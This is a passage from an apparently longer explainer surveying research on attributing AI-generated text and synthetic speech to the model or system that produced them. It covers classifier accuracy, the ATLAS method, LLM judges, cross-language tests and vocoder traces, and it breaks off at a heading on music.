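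| What differed between the models | Token frequencies only | Text in order | Chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data and nearly everything else (six public models) | 49.2% | 85.0% | 16.7% |
| Size (0.5, 1 and 3 billion parameters) | 39.0% | 55.6% | 33.3% |
| Learning rate (how far each step moves the weights) | 39.4% | 49.4% | 33.3% |
| Weight decay (a pull of the weights towards zero) | 37.9% | 43.0% | 33.3% |
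| Data order and starting weights | 44.5% | 46.1% | 33.3% |
| Starting weights only | 38.0% | 39.9% | 33.3% |

The last four rows compare models with the same architecture and 1 billion parameters. Even the starting weights leave a trace, but it is very weak. On the scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect accuracy, starting weights score 0.10, compared with 0.82 for the six public models.

The order of the training data seems to matter more than the starting weights. When only the order differed, the classifier based on token frequencies did better than when only the starting weights differed, and about as well as when both did. Suzuki and colleagues suggest that the effects of early training steps may accumulate, or that a model may be more sensitive to the data it was trained on last.

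They also trained some models for longer, on 1 trillion tokens, and tested them at six points from 10 billion tokens onwards. The models became harder to tell apart as training went on, whether they differed in data order or in starting weights. This is what the training objective should lead us to expect. If p is the distribution of the training text and q the model's, the average loss is

H(p) + D(p‖q)

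The first term depends only on the data, so training can only reduce the second, the divergence of the model from the data. Two models trained on the same data both move towards p, so they tend to become more alike. If their data differs, they move towards different distributions, and longer training doesn't remove that difference. Even a model that fitted its data perfectly would still have the style of that data.

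Some traces of training data were mundane. Among the six public models, "XXXX" was a sign of Sarashina2, a Japanese model, probably because its training text often had phone numbers and email addresses masked that way. Markdown headings were a sign of Mistral.

By contrast, Yu and colleagues almost perfectly separated GANs that differed only in their random seed. One likely reason is that each of their small pictures contained 49,152 colour values, while a text of a few hundred words has far fewer places where a slight difference in weights could show.

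The starting weights leave a stronger trace inside the model. *SeedPrints* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) identifies the seed a model started from by using biases that exist before training. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) reports that such a trace persists through training, even when two models get identical data in the same order. But these methods examine the model, so they can't help someone who has only a text.

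### If models are growing alike

Jiang, Chai and colleagues argue in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) that different models increasingly give the same answers. They sent 100 open-ended requests to 25 models, collected 50 answers to each request from each model, and measured how similar the answers' embeddings were. Unrelated answers score 0.1 to 0.2 on this measure, while answers to the same request by two different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82. Asked for a metaphor about time, most models wrote that time is a river. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both began advertising copy for phone cases with "Elevate your iPhone with our".

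If that is right, how can a classifier tell the models apart?

The similarity is less dramatic than it sounds. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reanalysed some of the same answers and found that even two answers with different ideas typically score about 0.7 for similarity if they respond to the same request. A river metaphor and a thief metaphor, for example, are both short, polished sentences about time. Some convergence remains after allowing for this, since pairs of answers in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. The river also appeared in 80.5% of the time metaphors that Schaeffer and colleagues collected from 15 newer models. They point out that it is a very old human metaphor too, and nobody has measured how often people would use it in the same test.

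The chat template seems to be one reason the metaphors for time are similar. When Kwon and Zou removed it, the metaphors became much more varied and included a mirror, an architect and a shadow.

Similarity and separability measure different things. An embedding score is high when two answers mean roughly the same thing, while a classifier relies on the differences between them. If two models both compare time to a river in 80% of their answers, the ratio of their rates for the comparison is 1, so it doesn't help the classifier tell them apart. The classifier can still use how often each model writes "the" and "overall".

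Even the embeddings contain some information about the source. For each request, Jiang and colleagues took the 50 most similar answers and counted how many models had written them. The average was about eight. It would be one if every model wrote in its own separate way, and Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that it would be about 22 if the source made no difference. Answers from the same model tend to cluster, although much less than they would if the models had nothing in common.

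One model's writing can closely resemble another's and still be identifiable. When Sun and colleagues left Grok-2 out of the training data, their classifier attributed 82.8% of Grok-2's responses to ChatGPT. When they trained a classifier on both models, it told the two apart 97.7% of the time.

Something similar may explain the mixed results of Desai and colleagues, who tested judges on stories, news articles and op-eds by 34 models from 11 labs. The best judges scored almost perfectly on the three largest American labs, which shows that current models have not all converged on one style. But the judges usually mistook Alibaba's Qwen3.8 models for GPT. Their mistakes show that Qwen3.8 resembles GPT. The judges had no labelled samples to learn from, however, and a classifier trained on both might separate them easily.

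Convergence between models limits how well short texts can be traced, because a short text leaves little room for small habits to add up. Sun and colleagues' classifiers improved as they were given more of a response, up to about 256 tokens, and a one-sentence metaphor is far shorter than that. When Jiang and colleagues asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two Qwen models returned the same nine words, so no classifier could tell from the text which model had written it.

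## Can a text be attributed when the topic or the model version is new?

Attribution mostly still works when the topic is new but is much less reliable when the model version is new. In a benchmark that varies both, the best method identified the right model family for 98.0% of texts on new topics, 84.3% of texts from new versions, and 74.3% when both were new. Some general-purpose language models can recognise text from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google almost perfectly without a list of candidates, but they almost never identify the exact model if it is less than a year old.

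### Why a near-perfect score can mislead

A classifier learns whatever separates its training examples. If those examples come from one release of each model, answering one style of prompt on a few subjects, the classifier may learn how GPT writes news stories, which is little help in attributing a patent. It may also learn how each model responds to that style of prompt, or a habit that the developer trains away in the next release. Once it gets nearly every training example right, there is almost no error left to learn from, so further training won't push it to find more lasting differences. Testing it on more text of the same kind won't reveal the problem.

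*Who's Behind the Text* trained four existing kinds of classifier on text from five model families. On new texts from the same models and subjects, all four scored between 99.50% and 99.58%. On text from later versions of the same families, they scored 70% to 72%, where chance is 20%.

### How ATLAS works

The same researchers propose a method called ATLAS (Authorship Tracing via Likelihood-based Attribution of Sources). It learns to imitate each family separately, then checks which imitation best predicts the disputed text. An imitation has to predict every token, so it can't get by on a few telltale features. The method has five steps:

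1. Take an existing language model, Qwen2.5-7B, and freeze its weights.
2. Give each family k its own small LoRA correction, so that a weight matrix W becomes W + BₖA. All families share A, but each has its own Bₖ and a learned vector that goes in front of the text. The additions amount to 0.33% of the model's parameters.
3. Train each family's version to predict the next token in that family's texts. The family label only determines which version to train.
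4. Run the disputed text through every version and record the probability that each one gives to each token.
5. Compare these probabilities token by token, limit how much any one token can count, and choose the family with the highest average score.

ATLAS needs sample texts from each family but not the family's own weights, so it is a black-box method.

In its simplest form, the score of family k on one token is

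rₖ = ∏ min(pₖ / pⱼ, 1)

where pₖ is the probability from family k's version, pⱼ is the probability from a rival's version, and the product runs over all rivals. The family that gives the token the highest probability scores 1, however large its lead. Every other family scores between 0 and 1.

Take two families and the sentence "Critics called the plan quixotic", with each word as one token. The probabilities are invented:

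| Token | Probability under A | Probability under B | A's score | B's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Critics | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.5 |
| called | 0.30 | 0.15 | 1 | 0.5 |
| the | 0.60 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.5 |
| plan | 0.10 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.5 |
| quixotic | 0.00001 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Average | | | 0.802 | 0.600 |

Without a cap, we would multiply the probabilities in each column, and the sentence would be about six times as probable under B as under A, although A predicted four of the five words better. With the cap, A scores higher, 0.80 to 0.60.

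The difference comes from the word "quixotic". If A's version had given it a probability a thousand times smaller, B's lead without the cap would grow from about 6 to about 6,000, while A's capped score would only fall from 0.802 to 0.800. With the cap, one token in a text of n tokens can't change a family's score by more than 1/n.

The full method also takes the square root, fourth root and eighth root of every token's score, and averages these with the original scores. Roots bring low scores closer to 1, which reduces the penalty for a poor prediction. In the example, this narrows A's lead to 0.85 against 0.79.

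The cap can make attribution harder, because a rare word sometimes does identify the model. But the use of such words may also be the habit most likely to disappear in the next release, and the test results suggest that the cap is worthwhile overall.

### New subjects and new versions

To test ATLAS, the researchers built MAABench, a collection of 228,520 texts generated by four versions each of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama. They trained every method only on the oldest version in each family, such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.6, and used the three later versions to test it on new models. For Claude, these were Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

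The texts cover six domains: four were available for training (news, encyclopedia articles, research abstracts and product reviews), and two appeared only in the tests (patent abstracts and forum questions). All five model families received the same details for each text, such as a headline, and the same instruction to write 90 to 220 words of continuous prose without headings, lists or other formatting. Subject matter and layout can therefore do little to identify which family wrote a text. Length could still help a little, because Claude's texts averaged 199 words and Mistral's 162.

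| Test | ATLAS | Best earlier method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar domains and versions | 99.72% | 99.58% |
| New domains | 97.97% | 95.31% |
| New versions | 84.30% | 71.98% |
| New domains and versions | 74.27% | 65.27% |

In the first two rows, the best earlier method is DA-MTL, a classifier designed to do detection and attribution together. In the last two rows, it is the kind of classifier that Sun and colleagues used to tell five chatbots apart. The researchers rebuilt both on a network the same size as the one in ATLAS, so a larger network doesn't explain the gap.

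The researchers also changed the prompt style in the test on new domains, which made it harder than its name suggests. Each model received a role, such as a patent specialist writing an abstract, instead of a list of requirements. ATLAS lost less than two percentage points with both changes.

New versions caused a much larger drop. To see which parts of the method helped, the researchers trained several variants on 10,000 texts per family:

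| Method | New versions | New domains and versions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best earlier classifier | 68.8% | 63.8% |
| ATLAS with the same correction for every family and no cap | 76.1% | 66.1% |
| Separate correction for each family, no cap | 78.2% | 67.0% |
| Separate corrections and the cap | 82.8% | 72.1% |

On new model versions, about half of the improvement came from predicting the text instead of the label. When the domain was also new, more than half came from the cap. On familiar versions, neither the cap nor the separate corrections changed accuracy by more than 0.7 points.

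ATLAS also needs fairly little data. With 1,000 texts per family, it scored 80.1% on new versions, more than any earlier classifier did with about 30,000. With a much smaller base model of 0.5 billion parameters, it still scored 78.3%. On new domains, however, the small model's accuracy fell to 88.2%, lower than that of the earlier classifiers with a large network.

### Errors that drift towards one family

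Accuracy varied widely between families. When both the domain and the version were new, ATLAS attributed 52.5% of Gemini's texts and 24.2% of GPT's to Claude. More than half of the newer Gemini texts were therefore easier to predict from Claude Opus 4.6's writing than from Gemini 2.5 Flash's. ATLAS correctly attributed more than 92% of Claude's texts.

This makes a verdict of "Claude" unreliable. Each family supplied the same number of texts, and for every 100 texts by Claude, ATLAS labelled a total of about 77 Gemini and GPT texts as "Claude". Even if ATLAS had recognised every Claude text, only about 57% of its "Claude" verdicts would have been right.

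Accuracy also fell as versions became more distant from the one in the training data. ATLAS was more accurate than one of the earlier classifiers on nearly every version, but on the newest GPT model the two were within 1.5 points of each other. The method seems to delay the need for retraining without removing it.

Some changes of model are easier to handle. On OpenTuringBench, an older collection of news articles by seven small open models, ATLAS scored 99.8% on familiar data and 99.7% when versions with about 70 billion parameters replaced the Llama and Qwen models. This fits the earlier finding that models of different sizes in one family share a trace. In a new release, the developer may change the training data and the final stages of training as well as the size.

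Raising the temperature lowered accuracy on OpenTuringBench to 89.7% for ATLAS and 84.4% for the best earlier method. Sun and colleagues found that classifiers could barely tell different temperatures apart, but a classifier trained at one temperature can evidently still do worse at another. The gap between methods was largest when the text switched from news to essays, with ATLAS at 95.7% and the best other method at 62.2%.

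### Naming a source without a list

ATLAS can only choose among families in its training data. Desai and colleagues removed this restriction by asking five general-purpose language models to name the developer, family and exact version of the model that generated each text. The five models had no web access or labelled samples, so they could use only what they had learned in training.

The texts came from 34 models by 11 labs, released between September 2024 and October 2026. Each model wrote 25 stories, 25 news articles and 25 op-eds, apart from a few refusals, for a total of 2,542 texts. In this test, a family means a line of models within a lab, such as Claude Opus.

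| Judge | Right lab, three large labs | Right lab, other eight | Right lab, all texts | Exact model | Right family |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 35.1% | 59.9% | 10.7% | 41.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8% | 19.8% | 49.7% | 5.8% | 31.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 12.0% | 44.8% | 7.1% | 27.9% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8% | 0.2% | 22.6% | 0.1% | 7.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7% | 0.1% | 11.1% | 0.0% | 3.1% |

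The three large labs are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash named the right lab less often than a program that always answered "Google", which would be right for about 15% of all the texts.

Fable 5.2 made two mistakes on the 973 texts from the large labs. It was slightly less accurate on Anthropic's texts (99.3%) than on the other two labs' (100%), so recognising related models doesn't explain its accuracy.

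A model can score high on one lab's texts just by naming that lab often. GPT-6.1 Sol answered "OpenAI" for 1,808 of the 2,542 texts. It correctly attributed 83% of the texts that OpenAI's models had written, but only 14% of its "OpenAI" answers were correct. Fable 5.2 does clearly better because it can tell the three large labs apart. Still, Anthropic's models had written only 297 (51%) of the 587 texts it attributed to Anthropic, and 39% of its "OpenAI" answers were correct.

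When Fable 5.2 named one of the other eight labs, it was right 79% of the time. It often failed to recognize texts from those labs, but an answer naming one of them was more reliable than an answer of "Anthropic" or "OpenAI". All these percentages depend on the mix of texts. Of the 34 writers, 21 were models from the other eight labs, and with fewer texts from those models, answers of "Anthropic" and "OpenAI" would be right more often.

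These results aren't comparable with ATLAS's lower 84.3% on new versions. The median story in the test by Desai and colleagues had about 2,000 words and the median news article 874, while texts in MAABench have at most 220. The judges may also have seen text from many versions of each family, whereas ATLAS was trained on only one. Only 29 texts from the large labs had fewer than 500 words, so there is little evidence on how the judges would do with a paragraph.

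### Why new models are so hard to name

The 35% for the other eight labs is an average of very different results. Fable 5.2 named the right lab for 92% of texts by Mistral Large 3, and it recognised several older Chinese models well. It did much worse on their successors:

| Lab | Earlier model | Right lab | Later model | Right lab |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | 93% | Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 0% |
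| Alibaba | Qwen3.6 27B (April 2026) | 89% | Qwen3.8 Max (September 2026) | 0% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V3.2 (December 2025) | 67% | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (September 2026) | 15% |
| Zhipu | GLM-4.7 (December 2025) | 26% | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | 0% |

Timing may be part of the reason, since all four later models came out after Fable 5.2's knowledge ends in June 2026. But GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon also came out after that, and Fable 5.2 named the right lab for all of their texts, so newness alone doesn't prevent attribution. The large labs seem to have kept a recognisable style from one release to the next, while some other labs' models came to write like a competitor's, possibly through distillation.

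The judges could rarely name the exact model that wrote a text when that model was new, even if it came from a large lab. Fable 5.2 named the exact model for 64% of texts from the three models released before mid-2025, but for only one of the 1,792 texts from the 24 models released in 2026. Opus 5.5 was right about half the time for the three older models and never for those from 2026. The judges usually named an older model from the same lab instead.

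Desai and colleagues conclude that success depends on how long a model has been public. A judge can't name a version it has never come across, and learning a version's style presumably takes many examples of its writing, which build up online over months or years. A judge's knowledge cut-off can't be the whole explanation. Kimi K2.5 came out five months before Fable 5.2's cut-off, and Fable 5.2 traced 93% of Kimi K2.5's texts to Moonshot but named the exact version at most once.

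A general model can often identify which large lab's style a text has, but it is likely to name an outdated version. A classifier trained on fresh samples avoids that problem, but it still has to distinguish closely related versions.

### Attribution across languages

A change of language is an even harsher test than a change of topic, because a model's favourite English words can't identify it in Japanese. Desai and colleagues had the same 34 models write op-eds in Bulgarian, French, Hindi, Japanese, Polish, Russian and Spanish. Opus 5.5 identified the right lab for 47.4% of them, compared with 49.1% of the English op-eds. For the three large labs, the figures were 98.2% and 99.1%.

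The other labs were harder to recognise in some languages, with 7.6% right in Hindi and 22.9% in Bulgarian. Each language had only five briefs, so the exact differences are unreliable. The results also don't prove that Opus 5.5 applied what it knew about a lab's English to other languages, because its training data may have included text by these models in all of those languages.

*MultiGhostBench* (Greco, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer answer by training a classifier in one language and testing it in another. It uses 928 machine-written books in Italian, Spanish, German, English, Chinese and Russian, with an average length of about 59,000 words. Five models wrote the books, each working from an outline, the previous passage and a running summary. The researchers cut the beginning and end of every book to remove clues such as titles and author names.

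When the training and test books were in the same language, the best classifiers scored perfectly or nearly so with 10 to 30 training books per model. These scores are less impressive than they sound, because a book is hundreds of times as long as a MAABench text and so provides much more evidence of a model's small writing habits. No method was best in every language and test.

Greco and colleagues also let the classifiers answer "none of these" when their confidence was too low, then left one model out of training at a time. This usually lowered scores more than a change of genre did. XLM-RoBERTa, a network first trained on text in many languages, did worse on this test in Italian, Chinese and English when trained on more books. Greco and colleagues suggest that it became overconfident and assigned books from the omitted model to models it had been trained on. With the larger training set,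 a simpler classifier that counts runs of words and characters did best on this test in five of the six languages.

The ranking reversed when the language changed. XLM-RoBERTa transferred best, although its success depended on the pair of languages. The simpler classifier and methods based on how predictable each token is scored close to zero for most pairs. Scores can fall this far below guessing because rejecting a book by a known model counts as an error.

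XLM-RoBERTa's success shows that some patterns in a model's writing carry over to another language. These could be patterns in how it builds a story or in which words it prefers. A multilingual network tends to represent a word and its translation similarly, so if a model often uses "whisper" in English, the network might detect the same preference in its Italian text.

Chinese was the hardest language for the classifiers to transfer to, but the easiest when they trained on a few Chinese books. Greco and colleagues suspect that the models were easier to tell apart in Chinese because the quality of their Chinese varied more. If so, some of the best clues in Chinese were flaws that don't appear in the same models' writing in other languages.

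Tests on books don't show how well attribution transfers between languages when texts are short. La Cava and colleagues (2026) studied multilingual attribution mainly on short news articles from two collections, covering 11 and 22 languages. According to Greco and colleagues, that study didn't include generators that were absent from training. A classifier from the same study, which uses eight statistics about how predictable a text is, was also tested in English on MAABench. It scored 74.4% on familiar data and 38.9% on new model versions, so such statistics seem to be a poor basis for attribution even within English.

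## Can synthetic speech and music be traced to the system that made them?

Programs can identify the system behind a synthetic voice almost perfectly if they trained on other clips from that system in the same collection. They do much worse on clips from a different collection, partly because they learn voices, languages and recording conditions along with the generator's trace. Most published tests on music check only whether a track is synthetic, not which system made it, and a small change in pitch can make a detector fail even if it was nearly perfect on unaltered tracks.

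### How a machine speaks

Many speech synthesisers work in two stages. First, an acoustic model turns the text into a description of the sound, usually a spectrogram, which records how strong each frequency is at each moment. Then a vocoder turns that description into a waveform. Voice conversion is similar but starts from a recording of one person and makes it sound like someone else.

Each stage can leave its own trace. The acoustic model sets the timing, pitch and broad shape of each sound, so its characteristic patterns should show in features such as rhythm and intonation. The vocoder fills in whatever the description leaves out. For example, a spectrogram usually omits phase, the position of each wave within its cycle, and different vocoders make different errors in reconstructing it. Neural vocoders also upsample, which can add the regular spectral peaks covered earlier.

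If two developers train different acoustic models but download the same vocoder, that vocoder generates all the audio from both systems. Their recordings share the vocoder's trace, just as images from different models share the trace of a common autoencoder, and can be told apart only by the traces of the acoustic models.

Some newer systems have no separate vocoder. VITS, for example, goes from text to waveform in a single network. Others replace the spectrogram with the compressed codes of a neural audio codec such as EnCodec. A separate network predicts the codes, and the codec's decoder turns them into sound. The decoder takes the vocoder's place, so systems with the same codec share its trace. *Codec-Based Deepfake Source Tracing via Neural Audio Codec Taxonomy* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) sorts codecs by their characteristics and traces a clip to a type of codec, which is possible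 even if the system that made the clip is new.

### Can a recording reveal the technique?

A good place to look for an answer is a collection that Wang, Yamagishi and colleagues (2019), in *ASVspoof 2019*, built to test the security of systems that recognise people by voice. It contains clips from 17 different synthesis and conversion systems, two of which appear twice, under the labels A01 to A19. All of them imitate speakers from one set of English recordings. Several pairs differ almost entirely in the second stage:

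| System | First stage | How it makes the waveform |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A04 | decision trees set the pitch and timing | joins snippets of recorded speech |
| A02 | neural network | WORLD, a classical vocoder |
| A01 | nearly the same network as A02 | WaveNet, a neural vocoder |
| A11 | Tacotron 2, a neural network | Griffin-Lim, a classical algorithm |
| A10 | Tacotron 2 | WaveRNN, a neural vocoder |
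| A07 | neural network | WORLD, then a GAN that makes the result sound more natural |

In *Source Tracing of Audio Deepfake Systems*, Klein, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained separate classifiers to identify three features of the system that made each clip. Their best network was 99.9% accurate at identifying whether the system started from text or speech, 99.4% accurate for the type of acoustic model, and 84.6% accurate for the type of vocoder.

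Nearly all the vocoder errors came from one system, A07. The network labelled 882 A07 clips "neural network" and made only 14 other mistakes. A07 uses a classical vocoder, WORLD, but then passes the sound through a GAN, and no training example had a GAN after the vocoder. The label is arguably half right, since a neural network processed the sound last. The error shows that a final processing step can hide the vocoder's trace.

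The 99.4% result for acoustic models is weaker evidence than it looks, because five of the seven kinds of acoustic model occur in only one system design. Decision trees, for instance, appear only in the design that joins snippets of recorded speech, so a classifier could learn to recognise the joins and get every "decision tree" answer right. To show that a technique leaves its own trace, a test would need several unrelated systems for each technique, with some of them left out of training.

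Klein and colleagues also tested a newer collection, MLAAD, which then had clips from 52 text-to-speech systems in many languages. Its labels were more specific, such as "HiFi-GAN" instead of "neural network". The best network's average F1 score was 93.3% for vocoders and 82.3% for acoustic models, so vocoders were now the easier of the two to identify. When they reused features from networks trained only to separate real speech from fake, the best scores were 40.2% for vocoders and 31.5% for acoustic models. Networks trained only for detection evidently discard much of the information that distinguishes one synthesiser from another.

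### Changing one part at a time

In *Understanding the Strengths and Weaknesses of SSL Models*, Pîrlogeanu, Stan and Cucu (2026) controlled the pipeline more tightly. They trained four text-to-speech architectures (FastPitch, VITS, Grad-TTS and Matcha-TTS) on 24 hours of speech by one woman. They saved nine checkpoints of each during training and added the developers' official version of each, for 40 in all.

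Researchers described each clip using features from wav2vec2 and w2v-BERT, two large networks trained on huge amounts of unlabelled speech. They then labelled the clip by a vote of the 56 most similar clips from known sources. This method identified the architecture with an F1 score of 0.98 and the exact checkpoint with a score of about 0.5, compared with 0.025 for guessing. VITS checkpoints were the easiest to tell apart.

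Then they changed one thing at a time:

| Test | Architecture F1, wav2vec2 | Architecture F1, w2v-BERT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each system's usual vocoder | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| The same vocoder in all clips | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Another system's vocoder in the disputed clips only | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| A new voice in the disputed clips only | 0.36 | 0.66 |

In the second row, three of the four architectures shared a vocoder (VITS kept its built-in one), and the score barely fell, so the acoustic model leaves a usable trace. But when only the disputed clips had an unfamiliar vocoder, the method made many more mistakes. A classifier can work without the vocoder's trace, but it relies heavily on that trace when it helps tell the known examples apart.

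The last row is harder to interpret because Pîrlogeanu and colleagues introduced the new voice by training each system further on 500 recordings of another woman, which changed each system's weights as well as its voice. When the known examples included clips in the new voice, the score was 0.99.

The words spoken in the clips also affected the checkpoint score. In the main test, no sentence appeared in both the known and the disputed clips. When the researchers allowed sentences to appear in both, a disputed clip's closest matches could include the same sentence read by a different checkpoint. The checkpoint score fell to 0.43 with wav2vec2 and 0.37 with w2v-BERT, while the architecture score stayed near 0.98.

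They also tried untrained networks with random weights, whose output is essentially noise. The vote identified the architecture behind the noise perfectly. But when the noise provided the only known examples, the vote scored 0.10 on clips from the trained systems, the same as a program that always gives one answer. So each untrained architecture leaves a trace in its output, but this method did not detect that trace after training.

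Researchers haven't settled whether the acoustic model or the vocoder is easier to identify. Klein and colleagues got opposite results on their two collections. *Audio Deepfake Source Tracing using Multi-Attribute Open-Set Identification and Verification* (Falez, Marteau and colleagues, 2025) found vocoders especially hard to identify, according to Pîrlogeanu and colleagues. The answer probably depends on which acoustic models and vocoders are among the candidates.

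### Voices, languages and recording conditions

Each system in a collection like MLAAD usually comes with its own voices and languages, so a classifier can learn to recognise those instead of the generator. Klein and colleagues saw this in their best network, which recognised only 26% of FastPitch's clips and attributed 38% to a version of Tacotron 2 that had many of the same voices in the test.

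Firc, Lička and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Pairwise Verification in Synthetic Speech Source Tracing*, trained classifiers to separate two closely related systems at a time. They report the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where both kinds of mistake are equally common, which is 50% for guessing.

| Pair | Main difference | Equal error rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MMS German and MMS Hungarian | language and training data | under 1% |
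| Bark-Small and Multi-Dataset Bark | training data | 2% |
| Bark and Bark-Small | size | 39% |
| Parler-Large and Parler-Mini | size | 49% |
| VITS and VITS-Neon, both trained on one voice | who trained it | 50% |

Systems with the same architecture were easy to tell apart if their training data differed and almost impossible if it didn't. In the pair with different training data, the classifier may have learned only to tell German from Hungarian. Firc and colleagues conclude that current methods depend heavily on the speaker and the recording channel. They also cite earlier work by Stan and colleagues, in which the F1 score fell from about 0.99 to 0.74 when all the clips had the same speaker.

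This doesn't prove that no classifier could separate the last two pairs. All five tests used features from one general-purpose speech network, which may not capture the relevant details. Pîrlogeanu and colleagues could partly separate checkpoints of one architecture with one voice. Yu and colleagues trained a network specifically to separate GANs that differed only in their random seed, and it succeeded.

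A cleaner way to remove the speaker as a clue is to have every generator imitate the same people saying the same things. In *Perceptible or Not?*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) had ten generators, including CosyVoice2, Qwen3-TTS and F5-TTS, each produce a version of the same 2,500 utterances by ten speakers. Their best classifier identified the generator correctly 99.7% of the time on familiar speakers, compared with 10% by chance. Its accuracy was 94.7% on new speakers reading familiar texts and 85.7% on speakers from another collection.

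So a large part of the trace does come from the generator. However, no system clones a voice perfectly, and a classifier could learn the errors in each generator's imitation. Those errors would still be a trace of the generator, but they might disappear as cloning improves. The results also depend heavily on the classifier, as a second one fell from 94.6% on familiar speakers to 64.2% on the other collection.

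Language can cause the opposite mistake, making one generator look like two. In *Forensic Similarity for Speech Deepfakes*, Negroni, Salvi and colleagues (2026) tested a program that compares two clips to check whether they came from the same source. It sometimes wrongly attributed clips from the same Hungarian or Dutch system to different sources. It made the same mistake with several VITS models trained on languages such as Latvian and Bulgarian. Negroni and colleagues suspect that systems with little training data in a language produce more variable speech.

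### Systems outside the training data

New speech generators appear constantly, so attribution needs to be open-set. Neamtu, Mihalache and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring the Unknown*, represent each known system k by a point pₖ, called a proxy, and train a network φ to place each clip a near the proxy of its own system and far from the others. The similarity between a clip and a system is

sₖ = cos(φ(a), pₖ)

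which is 1 when the two point in exactly the same direction. The program picks the system with the highest similarity, unless the distance 1 − max sₖ exceeds a threshold. If the threshold were 0.3, a clip with a best similarity of 0.9 would get that system's name, while one with a best similarity of 0.6 would count as unknown.

They tested this on a later version of MLAAD, with 140 systems and 51 languages. They merged versions of the same architecture, such as Llasa-1B and Llasa-3B, which left 110 known classes and 20 unfamiliar ones. They used half of the unfamiliar classes to set the threshold for rejecting a clip as unfamiliar. The program identified the right class for 99.76% of clips from known sources. With a threshold meant to catch 95% of clips from unfamiliar systems, it wrongly rejected 2.04% of clips from known ones.

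The speech features account for most of the 99.76%, since a very simple classifier with the same features scored 99.59%. The proxies helped much more with unfamiliar systems, where the simple classifier wrongly rejected 16.5% of known clips. On the standard split of an older MLAAD version, the method wrongly rejected 3.4% of known clips, compared with 8.3% in *Open-Set Source Tracing of Audio Deepfake Systems* (Klein, Tak and Khoury, 2025).

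These are the best open-set results so far, but the test was favourable. Neamtu and colleagues divided the known systems' clips at random, so the same voices and languages could appear in both training and testing. They also merged versions of the same system, so no unfamiliar system was another version of a known one. Without merging, false rejections rose to 9.6%. Image classifiers have the same difficulty with new generators related to known ones.

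Clips from other collections are a much harder test. *STOPA* (Firc, Chhibber and colleagues, 2025) presents a collection of nearly 700,000 clips designed to separate the effects of the acoustic model from those of the vocoder. It combines eight acoustic models and six vocoders into 13 systems, all trained on recordings of the same group of English speakers. Some systems share an acoustic model but have different vocoders. The researchers also trimmed silences and evened out the volume so that classifiers couldn't use either as a shortcut.

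Their test works like speaker recognition. A network trained on three systems turns a few clips from each of five other systems into a profile of that system, then compares new clips with those profiles. In principle, adding a new generator requires only a new profile, with no retraining. However, two networks trained this way had equal error rates of 45% to 50%, barely better than guessing. A third, trained on the larger set of systems in ASVspoof 2019, had rates of 35% to 40%. Matching only the vocoder or only the acoustic model was no easier, so the experiment couldn't show which stage leaves the stronger trace. The researchers attribute the poor results to the small number of training systems, noting that speaker recognition networks usually train on thousands of voices.

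Training on more systems helped only partly. In 2026, Firc and colleagues trained a network on 24 MLAAD systems. Its equal error rate was 8.6% on MLAAD but 30.8% on STOPA. Negroni and colleagues trained on 41 MLAAD systems and got an equal error rate of 10.5% on 41 others from MLAAD, but 25.6% on ASVspoof 2019 and 31.1% on a third collection. The lower error rates on MLAAD are therefore probably due in part to features of that collection. STOPA may also be inherently harder, because its systems share speakers and components.

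An investigator would also want far fewer false matches than these thresholds allow. When false matches were limited to 0.1%, the 2026 network by Firc and colleagues confirmed 19.3% of true matches on MLAAD and 1.2% on STOPA. Shortening clips from four seconds to half a second also raised the equal error rate from 14.5% to 24.9% when Negroni and colleagues trained and tested on ASVspoof 2019.

### Can people hear the trace?

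If the trace were audible, developers would tend to remove it as they made their systems sound better. Li and colleagues therefore edited clips in ways that people should barely notice and measured how many correct attributions their two best classifiers lost:

| Edit | Lost by WavLM-AASIST | Lost by w2v-BERT | Clips that passed an automatic check for inaudibility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small random changes to phase | 19.4% | 2.4% | 95.2% |
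| Noise above 6,000 Hz | 2.9% | 1.3% | 99.4% |
| One narrow band of frequencies weakened | 17.5% | 4.7% | 99.8% |
| Waveform rounded to 10 bits, with faint noise | 29.9% | 48.2% | 94.4% |
| Spectrum strongly smoothed | 48.3% | 20.7% | 2.0% |

Twenty listeners compared edited clips with the originals, and the strong smoothing was the only edit they consistently noticed. Yet rounding the waveform, which they mostly couldn't hear, eliminated nearly half of one classifier's correct answers. The classifiers must therefore depend on details that people don't hear. They depend on different details, since small phase changes lowered the first classifier's accuracy far more than the second's.

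Li and colleagues didn't retrain their classifiers on edited clips. Retraining might recover some of the lost accuracy, as it did for Yu and colleagues' image classifier on compressed images.

They also tested an audible change by having CosyVoice2 and HiggsAudioV3 produce happy, sad or angry speech, and conclude that this hardly affected attribution. That holds for CosyVoice2, where attribution never fell by more than about 1%. For HiggsAudioV3, it fell by at most 4% on the collection used to train the classifier, but on the other collection it fell by 11.9% with happy speech and 18.5% with angry speech. Audible style seems to matter more when the speakers are also unfamiliar to the classifier.

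### Keeping the song constant

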